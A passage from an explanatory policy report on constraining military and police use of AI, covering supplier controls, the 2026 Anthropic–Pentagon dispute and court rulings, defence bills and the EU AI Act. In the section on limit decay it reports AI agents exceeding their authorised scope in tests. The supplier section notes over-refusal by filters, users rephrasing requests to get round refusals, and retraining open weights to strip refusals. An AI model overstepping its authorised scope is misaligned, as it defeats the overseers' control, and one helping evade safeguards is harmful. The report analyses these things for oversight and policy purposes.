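| Licence or usage terms | They still bind the buyer, but the supplier can't see what users do | The buyer's own staff and auditors |
| Training that produces refusals | Yes, because the refusals are part of the model | Anyone with the logs; the supplier doesn't learn that a user got round a refusal |
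| Filters | Only if the buyer installs them and leaves them on | Whoever can read the filter's records |
| Hosting | No, if the government or another company runs the servers | In its own cloud, the supplier can see accounts and volumes of use |
| Updates | Only when the buyer accepts a new version | The buyer's testers, if they compare it with the old one |

Refusals and filters can also miss forbidden requests and block legitimate ones. An officer who wants a target list can ask the model to sort the day's tracks by speed and distance from the tanker, which looks like ordinary arithmetic. Suppose the port's staff send 1,000 requests a day, and ten of them break the licence. A filter that blocks 90% of the forbidden requests and 1% of the others stops nine forbidden requests and about ten legitimate ones, so just over half of its blocks are mistakes. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude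 similarly refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix this, but a port under attack would have no time for that.

### Open-weight models

A supplier has the least control over a model when it publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers without the supplier's filters, and can retrain it to remove its refusals. The supplier can't close an account or recall the copies, so it can limit use only through the licence.

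Meta released its Llama models openly, under terms that forbade military use. In 2024, Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on ChatBIT, a tool for military questions that they had built on an early Llama model. Meta called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised and contrary to its policy, but it had no practical way to stop the researchers, and outsiders learned of the work because they published it. The paper describes a research project built on a small, old model, so it is weak evidence that Chinese units use Llama in operations. It is much better evidence that a licence can't keep a model from a foreign army. A few days after the press reported on ChatBIT, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

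Open weights have the opposite advantage for the port, since no supplier can withdraw the model during a war. But the port then has to write and enforce every limit itself.

### What "any lawful use" permits

Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum requires an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The version the Pentagon offered Anthropic also covered its contractors and subcontractors.

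A lawful use can still be a bad one. For example, no law clearly forbids the port from ranking targets with a model tested only on shift reports. Some limits exist only as departmental policy. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons to allow a use it previously forbade, without any change to the contract. A supplier could ask for a term that refers to the policy in force at signing, but the government would have reason to refuse, because it would then need a company's consent to change its own rules.

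The government's own lawyers make the first decision about what is lawful, and on a classified network the supplier has no way to check it. The clause also permits lawful tasks without requiring the model to perform all of them, so a buyer who cares about refusals has to specify separately which ones it will accept.

### The Anthropic dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those restrictions in place, a Pentagon agency vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office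 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things that existing law "was not written to address", and that the model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language from December to March.

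On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were understandable but gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

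Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that he used two statutes, which is why two courts became involved. Michael wrote the main risk memorandum, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on contract terms. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its organisations to remove Claude within 180 days.

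Two incidents had worried the Pentagon. Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. The officer at the port has 35 seconds to judge an approaching drone, so an exception that depends on a phone call would be useless to her. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, cited in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), this operation was the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

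### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction on 26 March against the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and the designation under the narrower statute. She delayed the injunction for seven days and wrote that the Pentagon could still change suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

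The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand and misapplied the statute. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to installed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also found the officials' conduct hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because they had threatened to treat Claude as essential, kept negotiating after the designation, and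 discussed working with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model. She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. MeriTalk reports that the ruling also covered eight other agencies' orders to stop using Anthropic's products.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the court, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Some reports have confused who wrote which opinion.

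| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct counts | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Disputed words | "or otherwise subvert" | "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because of a contract dispute |
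| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports Katsas's reasoning that Anthropic "manipulates" how its product works by training Claude to decline certain tasks, and that the statute covers what a supplier does to a product regardless of why. RedState quotes him as having "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble. He also accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude entirely instead of reviewing it system by system. Henderson replied that "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute's list, so it should cover only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked.

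Both courts could be right about the designations because they applied different statutes, and Katsas accepted that Lin's reading of hers was reasonable. But the difference in statutes doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about motive. Lin relied partly on Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had risen. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking a deal through years of public advocacy by the company. That is good evidence that the contract started the dispute, but it doesn't explain why the government went so far beyond ending the contract. Lin's evidence bears more directly on that question.

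The courts also disagreed about the supplier's power. Lin emphasized that Anthropic could do nothing after installation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Every company that trains a model has that power. According to National Law Review, the ruling could even reach a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. If refusals built in by training make a supplier risky, suppliers have a reason to remove them and rely on contract terms, where breaches are harder to detect, though it is unclear whether this would protect the suppliers.

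Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the panel relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, however. The full court had apparently not ruled on the request by the end of November, and the designation the panel upheld remains in force.

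Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms prohibited weapons development and battlefield management. Those prohibitions would go well beyond the two restrictions in dispute, and RedState reports that Anthropic does allow weapons development.

### Who should decide

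Voters can remove a government but not a supplier's chief executive. A supplier can also change its policy or be sold to owners with different views, forcing a military that has built a war plan around its model to adapt. Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical product. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit's similar concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

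This argument is strong against a supplier that can intervene during an operation, but much weaker against one that states its limits before the sale and has no access afterwards. A buyer can test for refusals in advance and buy something else if it finds too many. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Suppliers also know things that buyers don't. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from understanding how the models behave, including "their capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". If the maker of the port's interceptor says that its classifier fails in fog, the port should test it in fog before overruling the maker. But this knowledge supports Anthropic's restriction on weapons better than its restriction on surveillance. Reliability can be measured, so a limit based on it can end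 when the model passes an agreed test. Whether a government should be able to assemble a picture of every citizen's life is a political question however reliable the model is, and legislators have a better claim to answer it than engineers do. Until they answer it, a company may still decline to sell for that purpose.

How much a supplier's refusal matters depends on the alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns. If he was right, the Pentagon could get the same service elsewhere, so Anthropic's refusal could hardly leave the military helpless and gave the public little protection.

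### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified use within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to the excerpts it published, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or departmental policy requires human control. OpenAI later added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would provide the models only through the cloud, keep its own safety software running and involve employees with security clearances.

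The weapons clause depends on Pentagon policy, which Trump has ordered the department to rewrite. Even the 2023 directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot. OpenAI's control of the cloud could be a stronger safeguard than the clause, because the company can see at least some of what happens there and a cloud model can't steer a drone that has lost its radio link. The model could still choose the drone's target before launch, however. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater", though his company had just lost the business to OpenAI.

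Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly accepted "all lawful use" for classified work in February 2026 without comparable published limits. Press accounts from April say Google's agreement permits any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly also says the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto a lawful operation. If those accounts are accurate, the agreement states an intention that Google can't enforce.

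| Supplier | Permission | Stated limits | Means of enforcing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | Most military uses | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | Contract and training; no access after installation |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Autonomous weapons, where law or policy requires human control; deliberate domestic surveillance | Cloud hosting, its own safety software and cleared staff |
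| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | Similar subjects, worded as intentions | No veto |
| xAI, as reported | All lawful use | None published | None published |

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped both pledges in February 2025. The pledges were not contractual, so Google could change them by publishing a blog post, and buyers or citizens who had relied on them could not enforce them.

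Microsoft enforced its terms after a sale. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In September the company disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after examining its own business records without reading the customer's data. The case shows that hosting can give a supplier power even over a military customer. But journalists found the breach before Microsoft did, and the *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data soon after the first article. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the ministry. If the unit had used its own servers, Microsoft would probably have had no records to examine.

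### Keeping authority with the state

A government can keep the final decision and still benefit from what suppliers know. It can write the limits itself, require each supplier to disclose where its model is unreliable, and make sure it can replace any supplier that refuses a use it considers necessary. This removes the need for supplier vetoes or government threats, but only if the replacement is ready.

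In March, the Pentagon declared Claude a danger but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that American forces used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed.

Suppose the maker of the port's drone-defence system may withdraw with 30 days' notice, and the port needs 180 days to test and install another. For the remaining 150 days it falls back on the old watch, which lets three more drones through each day. That adds up to 450 drones, and far more if the port has already dismissed its spotters. In general, the cost is

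(R − N) × d

where R is the time the port needs to replace the system, N is the notice period, and d is the number of additional drones that get through each day. If R is shorter than N, the port loses nothing.

The port could lengthen N by contract. It could also require the supplier to deposit a copy of the software with a third party, so that the port can keep running the last approved version after a dispute. This would prevent a sudden loss of the software, but the old version would gradually become less effective because nobody would adapt it to the enemy's new drones.

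The port could shorten R by keeping a second supplier's system tested and connected to the same radar. This would cost money every year, even in quiet years, and may help less than expected with language models. Different models can behave in nearly opposite ways when given the same instruction, as they did in Payne's crisis games. The port would therefore have to test its objective and limits again with the second model before it needed to switch.

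When a government can easily replace a supplier, any limit that only the supplier imposes is also weaker, because the government can switch to a company that asks for fewer. Contracts are therefore a poor way to set a society's most important limits. They are better suited to limits that follow from how a particular product performs. Limits on what the state may do at all need to be set in statute and enforced by someone inside the government.

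### Questions the contract must answer

1. Which uses does the contract permit, and does "lawful" include departmental policy? If the policy changes, do the permitted uses change with it?
2. Which uses does the supplier consider unreliable, on what evidence, and which test result would end each restriction?
3. Which requests will the model refuse, and has the buyer tested those refusals on the exact version it will install?
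4. Who can grant an exception, how quickly, and what does the system do while it waits for an answer?
5. Who runs the servers and filters, who can read the logs, and which independent person with the right clearance checks them for breaches?
6. Can the supplier change, slow or switch off the system after installation, and who must approve an update?
7. Do the same limits bind contractors and anyone else who receives the model or a modified copy?
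8. How much notice must each side give before ending the contract, and can the buyer replace the system within that time?
9. What may each side do about a breach, short of cutting off the service or blacklisting the company?

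## Enforcing limits inside a government after deployment

A limit can stop working after deployment even if nobody decides to abandon it. Suppose the port's system has passed its tests, a senior official has approved it, and the supplier's contract repeats the limits. A year later, the software and its tasks may have changed, and the crew may never have worked without it.

### How limits decay

People can gradually start using a system for tasks that nobody approved. The port bought its interceptor to stop drones over closed water. Then someone uses its cameras to follow fishing boats, and later someone adds fast boats to its target list. An auditor can see this in the logs if each entry records the place, the type of target and the purpose. If the share of entries outside the written approval rises from 1% to 8% in six months, the port should stop the new uses or submit them for approval.

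A language model is harder to audit because officers write their requests in ordinary words, so an auditor has to read a sample. If 1% of requests break the rules, the auditor must read about 300 chosen at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that does.

Updates can change a system a great deal without any one of them looking important. Suppose each monthly update changes the classifier's answer on 1% of the port's recorded tracks, and officials decide each time that this is too little to require a new review. If later updates don't reverse earlier ones, then after a year the share of tracks on which the software differs from the approved version is about

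1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

The port should therefore compare each new version with the one that officials last approved, not with last month's. It also needs to know which answers changed. If one per cent changed, that would be ten of a day's 1,000 objects, and those ten could be every light aircraft that crosses the bay.

Emergency exceptions become routine when renewing them is easier than meeting the requirement. The number in force is roughly the number granted each month multiplied by the average number of months each one lasts. If the port grants two a month and each lasts a month, about two are in force at a time. If renewals extend the average to a year, about 24 are in force, although the port still grants only two a month. A report that counts only new exceptions would not show this increase, so the port should also track the average age of those in force. An expiry date helps only if officials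 need new evidence to renew. After several renewals, the port should probably change the rule openly, because the emergency has become normal.

The port also becomes less able to enforce any limit as its staff forget how to work without the system. At first, if a commander found a fault and switched the system off, three more drones a day would get through. If the watch is out of practice and now stops only 11 drones a day instead of 16, switching the system off lets eight more through. The commander then has a strong reason to keep running a system that he knows is breaking its limits. The port can measure the watch's skill in exercises where the watch works alone while the system stays ready to take over. Some of these exercises should take place at night and without warning.

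The port can't replace these checks with better instructions to the system. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their authorised scope during tests, which suggests that instructions don't reliably keep a system within its limits. Keeping the port's language model disconnected from the launcher is safer, because that limit holds even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. Separate software should record the model's attempted actions.

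### Who can enforce a limit

Someone has to read the logs and have the power to act on them. In the United States, the main candidates are these:

| Enforcer | What they can see of classified use | What they can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders | Whatever their own units record, as it happens | Switch the system off, narrow its area, discipline staff or begin a court martial |
| The Pentagon's operational test office | Classified test results, and data from operations if units share it | Report to the defence secretary and Congress |
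| Inspectors general | Nearly all records, unless the defence secretary blocks an inquiry on national security grounds | Report findings, recommend changes and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors |
| Congress | What the department reports and what witnesses tell its members and cleared staff | Withhold money, hold hearings, delay appointments and change the law |
| Courts | What the parties present, except state secrets that the government withholds | Order officials to stop, award damages or convict |

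Commanders can act fastest. If a fault causes one false engagement a day, a commander who notices it can stop it within the hour. If the fault continues until an inspector general reports nine months later, it will have caused about 270. But the commander may also be the person who broke the limit, and superiors will judge him mainly by how many drones reach the ships. The port can reduce this conflict of interest by automatically sending a copy of the log to an office outside his chain of command.

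Inspectors general are independent of the commander, but the president can dismiss them. In January 2025, Trump removed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

Congress controls spending, but it often uses milder pressure than cutting off funds. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds that the Senate's defence bill contains many reporting duties and restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The table of contents of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists two separate limits on travel funds for the under secretary for research and engineering, and a section on oversight of the Pentagon's rules of engagement. Losing a travel budget may persuade an official to send an overdue report, but to stop a weapon, Congress would have to forbid spending on it.

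Congress can also ask suppliers what they know, but this may become harder. Banner and Backbone's newsletter *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks* reports that, under a recent executive order, companies with federal contracts have to inform the White House if they receive questions from Congress about that work. As the newsletter describes it, the order doesn't forbid them to answer, but a company that depends on government contracts may answer more cautiously.

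Courts can force a government to obey limits, but only if someone brings a case. Judges learned how Claude works on classified networks because Anthropic had lost business and could sue. The family of a person killed abroad by a faulty weapon would usually find it much harder to get an American court to hear their claim, and might never learn that software was involved.

### The US defence bill for 2027

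Congress puts many of its rules for military AI into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises spending. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 in June 2026. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists what the systems it covers would have to do:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
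- include a way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe that permits manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic used to select targets;
- operate within international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The committee would also write the existing review process for autonomous weapons into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would forbid using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the text bans lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

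The main advantage of these rules is that they would be statute. Trump rescinded the 2024 list of forbidden uses by signing a memorandum, but he could not remove a nuclear ban that way if Congress enacted one. The weakness is in the wording. The rules still do not quantify "appropriate levels", and a system that *allows* supervision may get very little during a raid.

Target-selection records would help more, provided the port stores the sensor data, the software version, the reported probability, the threshold, and what the officer saw and did. Engineers often can't explain a learned classifier's logic in a form that a person can follow, but an investigator with these records can run the same data through the same version and test what would have changed the answer. If a language model ranked the target, its written explanation is weaker evidence, because it may not describe what actually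 produced the ranking.

The repository's most useful feature is its record of near misses, in which the system proposes to shoot at something harmless and only the officer or the area limit prevents it. Suppose the port normally has one false engagement and ten near misses a month, and then a fault doubles both rates. Even without a fault, about one month in four would have two or more false engagements, so seeing two is weak evidence of a fault. Only about one month in 290 would have twenty or more near misses by chance, if they are independent of each other. Counting near misses therefore lets the port detect the fault much sooner, perhaps before it kills anyone.

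A military repository of near misses works only if people report them. If officers expect to be punished for each report, the number of reports will fall even though the danger hasn't changed. Civil aviation deals with this by giving some protection to pilots who promptly report their own mistakes, and the military would need something similar.

### Rival bills

The committee's text largely follows a bill that two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced on 8 June. Arms Control Association reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft, so the rules had some support from both parties. The committee also took substantial parts from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Kelly had introduced on 4 June.

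Other senators proposed different limits. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban AI from nuclear targeting, which the committee's text does not do. Her ban would come closer to addressing the problem of a leader who makes the final decision but chooses only among options that a machine prepared. If officials read "targeting" broadly, it might also rule out harmless help with planning. The other Democratic senators' proposals, including one from Elissa Slotkin, protect people in the United States from surveillance more specifically than the committee's text does.

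The House took a lighter approach, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain. The table compares the two committees' versions.

| | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | Writes detailed rules into law | Tells the Pentagon to update its own policy within a year |
| Who is responsible | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" | The policy must include procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and terminates a use of force |
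| Incidents | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | A programme to find, track, analyse and fix AI faults and vulnerabilities |
| Wider use of AI | A department-wide system for deploying AI agents | A framework for deploying new models quickly |

The Senate and House Armed Services Committees both want more military AI and more control over it. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* describes the Senate's plan for AI agents, and MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes the House's rapid-deployment framework. The House's incident programme covers development, procurement and operation, so it could catch a fault before a system is fielded. The Senate's explicit mention of near misses is better suited to weapons already in use.

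Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could make detailed rules expire after one or two years, which would force it to revisit them as the technology changes. Expiration dates make sense for technical requirements, such as what a log must contain. They are riskier for the nuclear ban, which could lapse simply because Congress was too busy or divided to renew it.

### Whether the provisions became law

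No final law existed by 4 December 2026, so it was still unclear which provisions would survive. The House narrowly passed its version on 22 July. An attempt to begin debate in the Senate had failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) attributes the failed vote to Democratic opposition to the government's handling of the war with Iran. The rules on autonomous weapons were therefore held up by a dispute that had little to do with them.

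Committee staff have since been negotiating a compromise. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress in October to include strong safeguards in the compromise. On 3 December, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the process for a Senate vote on a large bill that might combine the NDAA with government funding. He said negotiators were still working on the text (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*).

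If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so similar rules would probably return next year. But the delay matters for a proposal meant to set limits before AI enters military use. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon plans to choose a leader for its new Autonomous Warfare Command by early January.

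### Waivers Congress must hear about

Some duties are in force whatever happens to the new bill. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* reproduces a law that requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and give the waiver's expected duration. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The law also covers "any successor directive", so the requirement would still apply if the Pentagon replaced the current one.

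Earlier laws require a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 law requires those reports to cover legal reviews too.

These duties inform Congress but don't give it a veto. A system that averages one false engagement a day would make about 30 in 30 days. Basumallik and colleagues also note that nothing requires a new notice when the Pentagon extends a waiver, and that old waivers might not appear in the yearly reports. An exception could therefore become routine without Congress noticing. They propose a notice for each extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date. The Senate's new text doesn't directly address waivers, so it doesn't fill the gap.

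Another gap in the law is that it covers only waivers under the directive. It might not require a report if the Barrier Removal Board waived a different testing rule, or if the Pentagon rewrote the directive so that fewer weapons needed review. Congress would still be briefed on the rewrite, but it would not be notified of each weapon that became exempt.

### Cuts to the test office

The Senate committee would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that these systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The administration's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

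Suppose the office can now examine 30 AI systems a year. If its work shrank in proportion to its budget, it could examine only ten. Government auditors have counted more than 300 AI projects, so checking each one once would take more than 30 years instead of more than ten. In practice, the office would test the most dangerous systems first, and some projects need little testing. But it would have less time to repeat tests after updates, which is how it detects decay. The individual services could do more of their own testing, but they want their weapons to pass.

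In early December, the cut was still only a request. Congress had not passed a full-year budget, and a temporary funding law kept the department at 2026 spending levels until 11 December.

In the 2026 law, Congress also gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard framework for assessing its AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues note that "major" means at least 500 users a year. The number of users is a poor measure of how much harm a system can do, since this threshold covers a writing assistant with thousands of users but might exclude a targeting tool that 40 officers use.

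### Who answers for a breach

Suppose the interceptor shoots down a light aircraft and kills the pilot. The supplier's latest update had made the classifier worse in fog. The commander had extended the firing area under an emergency exception that he kept renewing. The officer approved the shot in two seconds during a raid. The supplier, the commander and the officer can each truthfully say that the shot would not have happened without what the other two did.

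Prosecutors may be unable to convict any of the people involved, because they usually have to prove intent or recklessness, and an honest mistake under pressure is often neither. A commander can be liable for crimes by subordinates that he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent, but software can't commit a crime. It would be easier to hold the commander to his own duty to take precautions when he extended the area.

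A 1988 US Supreme Court ruling separately protects the supplier. Under it, a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. This gives the supplier a reason to report the fault in fog. The warning also makes the official who accepted the risk more accountable for that decision.

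The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, no matter who made the mistake. But making the state pay may not change anyone's behaviour. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, the United States paid $61.8 million to the victims' families, and no officer faced a court martial.

The House committee's requirement to identify the people responsible would spare investigators from having to reconstruct the chain of decisions afterwards. But it could do harm if the Pentagon names only the people most directly involved in firing. The clause covers commanders and operators, so it doesn't clearly cover a supplier or an official who approved an update without a new test. The port should name those people too, and record what each had the power to refuse.

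After a breach, an investigator can ask whether each person could have prevented it, given what they knew and the time they had. The supplier could have, if it knew about the fog and kept quiet. The commander could have too, since he or she had weeks to reconsider the exception. The officer probably could not, if her screen showed a probability of 0.99 and no camera picture. Shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100%, since two people can each be fully responsible for failing to make a choice that would have saved the pilot. But if the log doesn't record what the officer saw, she can't show that she had no real choice, and she may be blamed because she pressed the button.

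## Setting limits for policing, borders and domestic intelligence

So far the port has used its system on drones and boats. Suppose the harbour police now want cameras in the ferry terminal, which 20,000 people pass through each day (another invented figure). Live facial recognition software would measure each face, compare it with a watchlist of people the police want to find, and alert an officer when a face is similar enough to one on the list.

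The law of war doesn't apply in peacetime, so belonging to a particular group doesn't make anyone in the terminal a lawful target. Human rights law fully protects everyone there, including the suspects. They also can't easily avoid the system. An islander with a hospital appointment has to take the ferry, and while she could leave her phone at home to avoid being tracked through it, she can't avoid face recognition that way.

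The objective is also harder to write. The port usually finds out within a minute whether a drone was hostile, but police have no comparable way to check "public safety". If they score the system by arrests, it can score well by finding people who missed a court date for shoplifting, which may prevent no violence. Predicting "risk" is a worse objective, because arrest records partly reflect where officers have looked. A model trained on them sends officers back to the same streets, where they make more arrests that seem to confirm the prediction.

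### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed general law on these uses. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. A supplier can try to evade the ban by adding other evidence and arguing that the prediction no longer rests "solely" on profiling. The ban also generally does not cover predictions about where crime will happen rather than who will commit it.

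The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine and foreseeable terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

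Even then, a member state must first pass a national law allowing the use. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency the police can start first and ask for approval within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop and delete everything.

Most other police and border systems count as "high-risk", including lie detectors, tools that assess evidence or travellers, and searches of recorded footage. Their makers will have to test them, use suitable data, keep logs and design them for human oversight. For facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national law can exempt police and border forces. An amendment in July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties to December 2027. Until then, the bans apply without most of the duties that would reveal errors in permitted systems.

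Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* recommends a British law inspired by this model. The civil-liberties group Statewatch disagrees. Its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls the Act's safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable". This criticism is too harsh on the four-year sentence and the 24-hour deadline, which an auditor can check. It is fairer about the terrorism exception, because a government could call an attack on a large city foreseeable in almost any month.

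### One camera inside and outside the law

The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on the purpose, regardless of who operates the system, so whether the Act covers the terminal's cameras could change within a week.

On Monday the police use the cameras to look for a murder suspect, with a judge's approval, and the Act applies. On Tuesday the domestic intelligence service uses the same cameras with its own list to find a suspected foreign agent. If national security is the only purpose, the Act doesn't apply to that use, even if police officers are watching the screens. On Wednesday the service gives the police the name of a man on its list, and they search the crowd for him because he is also wanted for theft. That is law enforcement, so the Act applies again and probably forbids the search, since ordinary theft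 is not on the Act's list of serious crimes.

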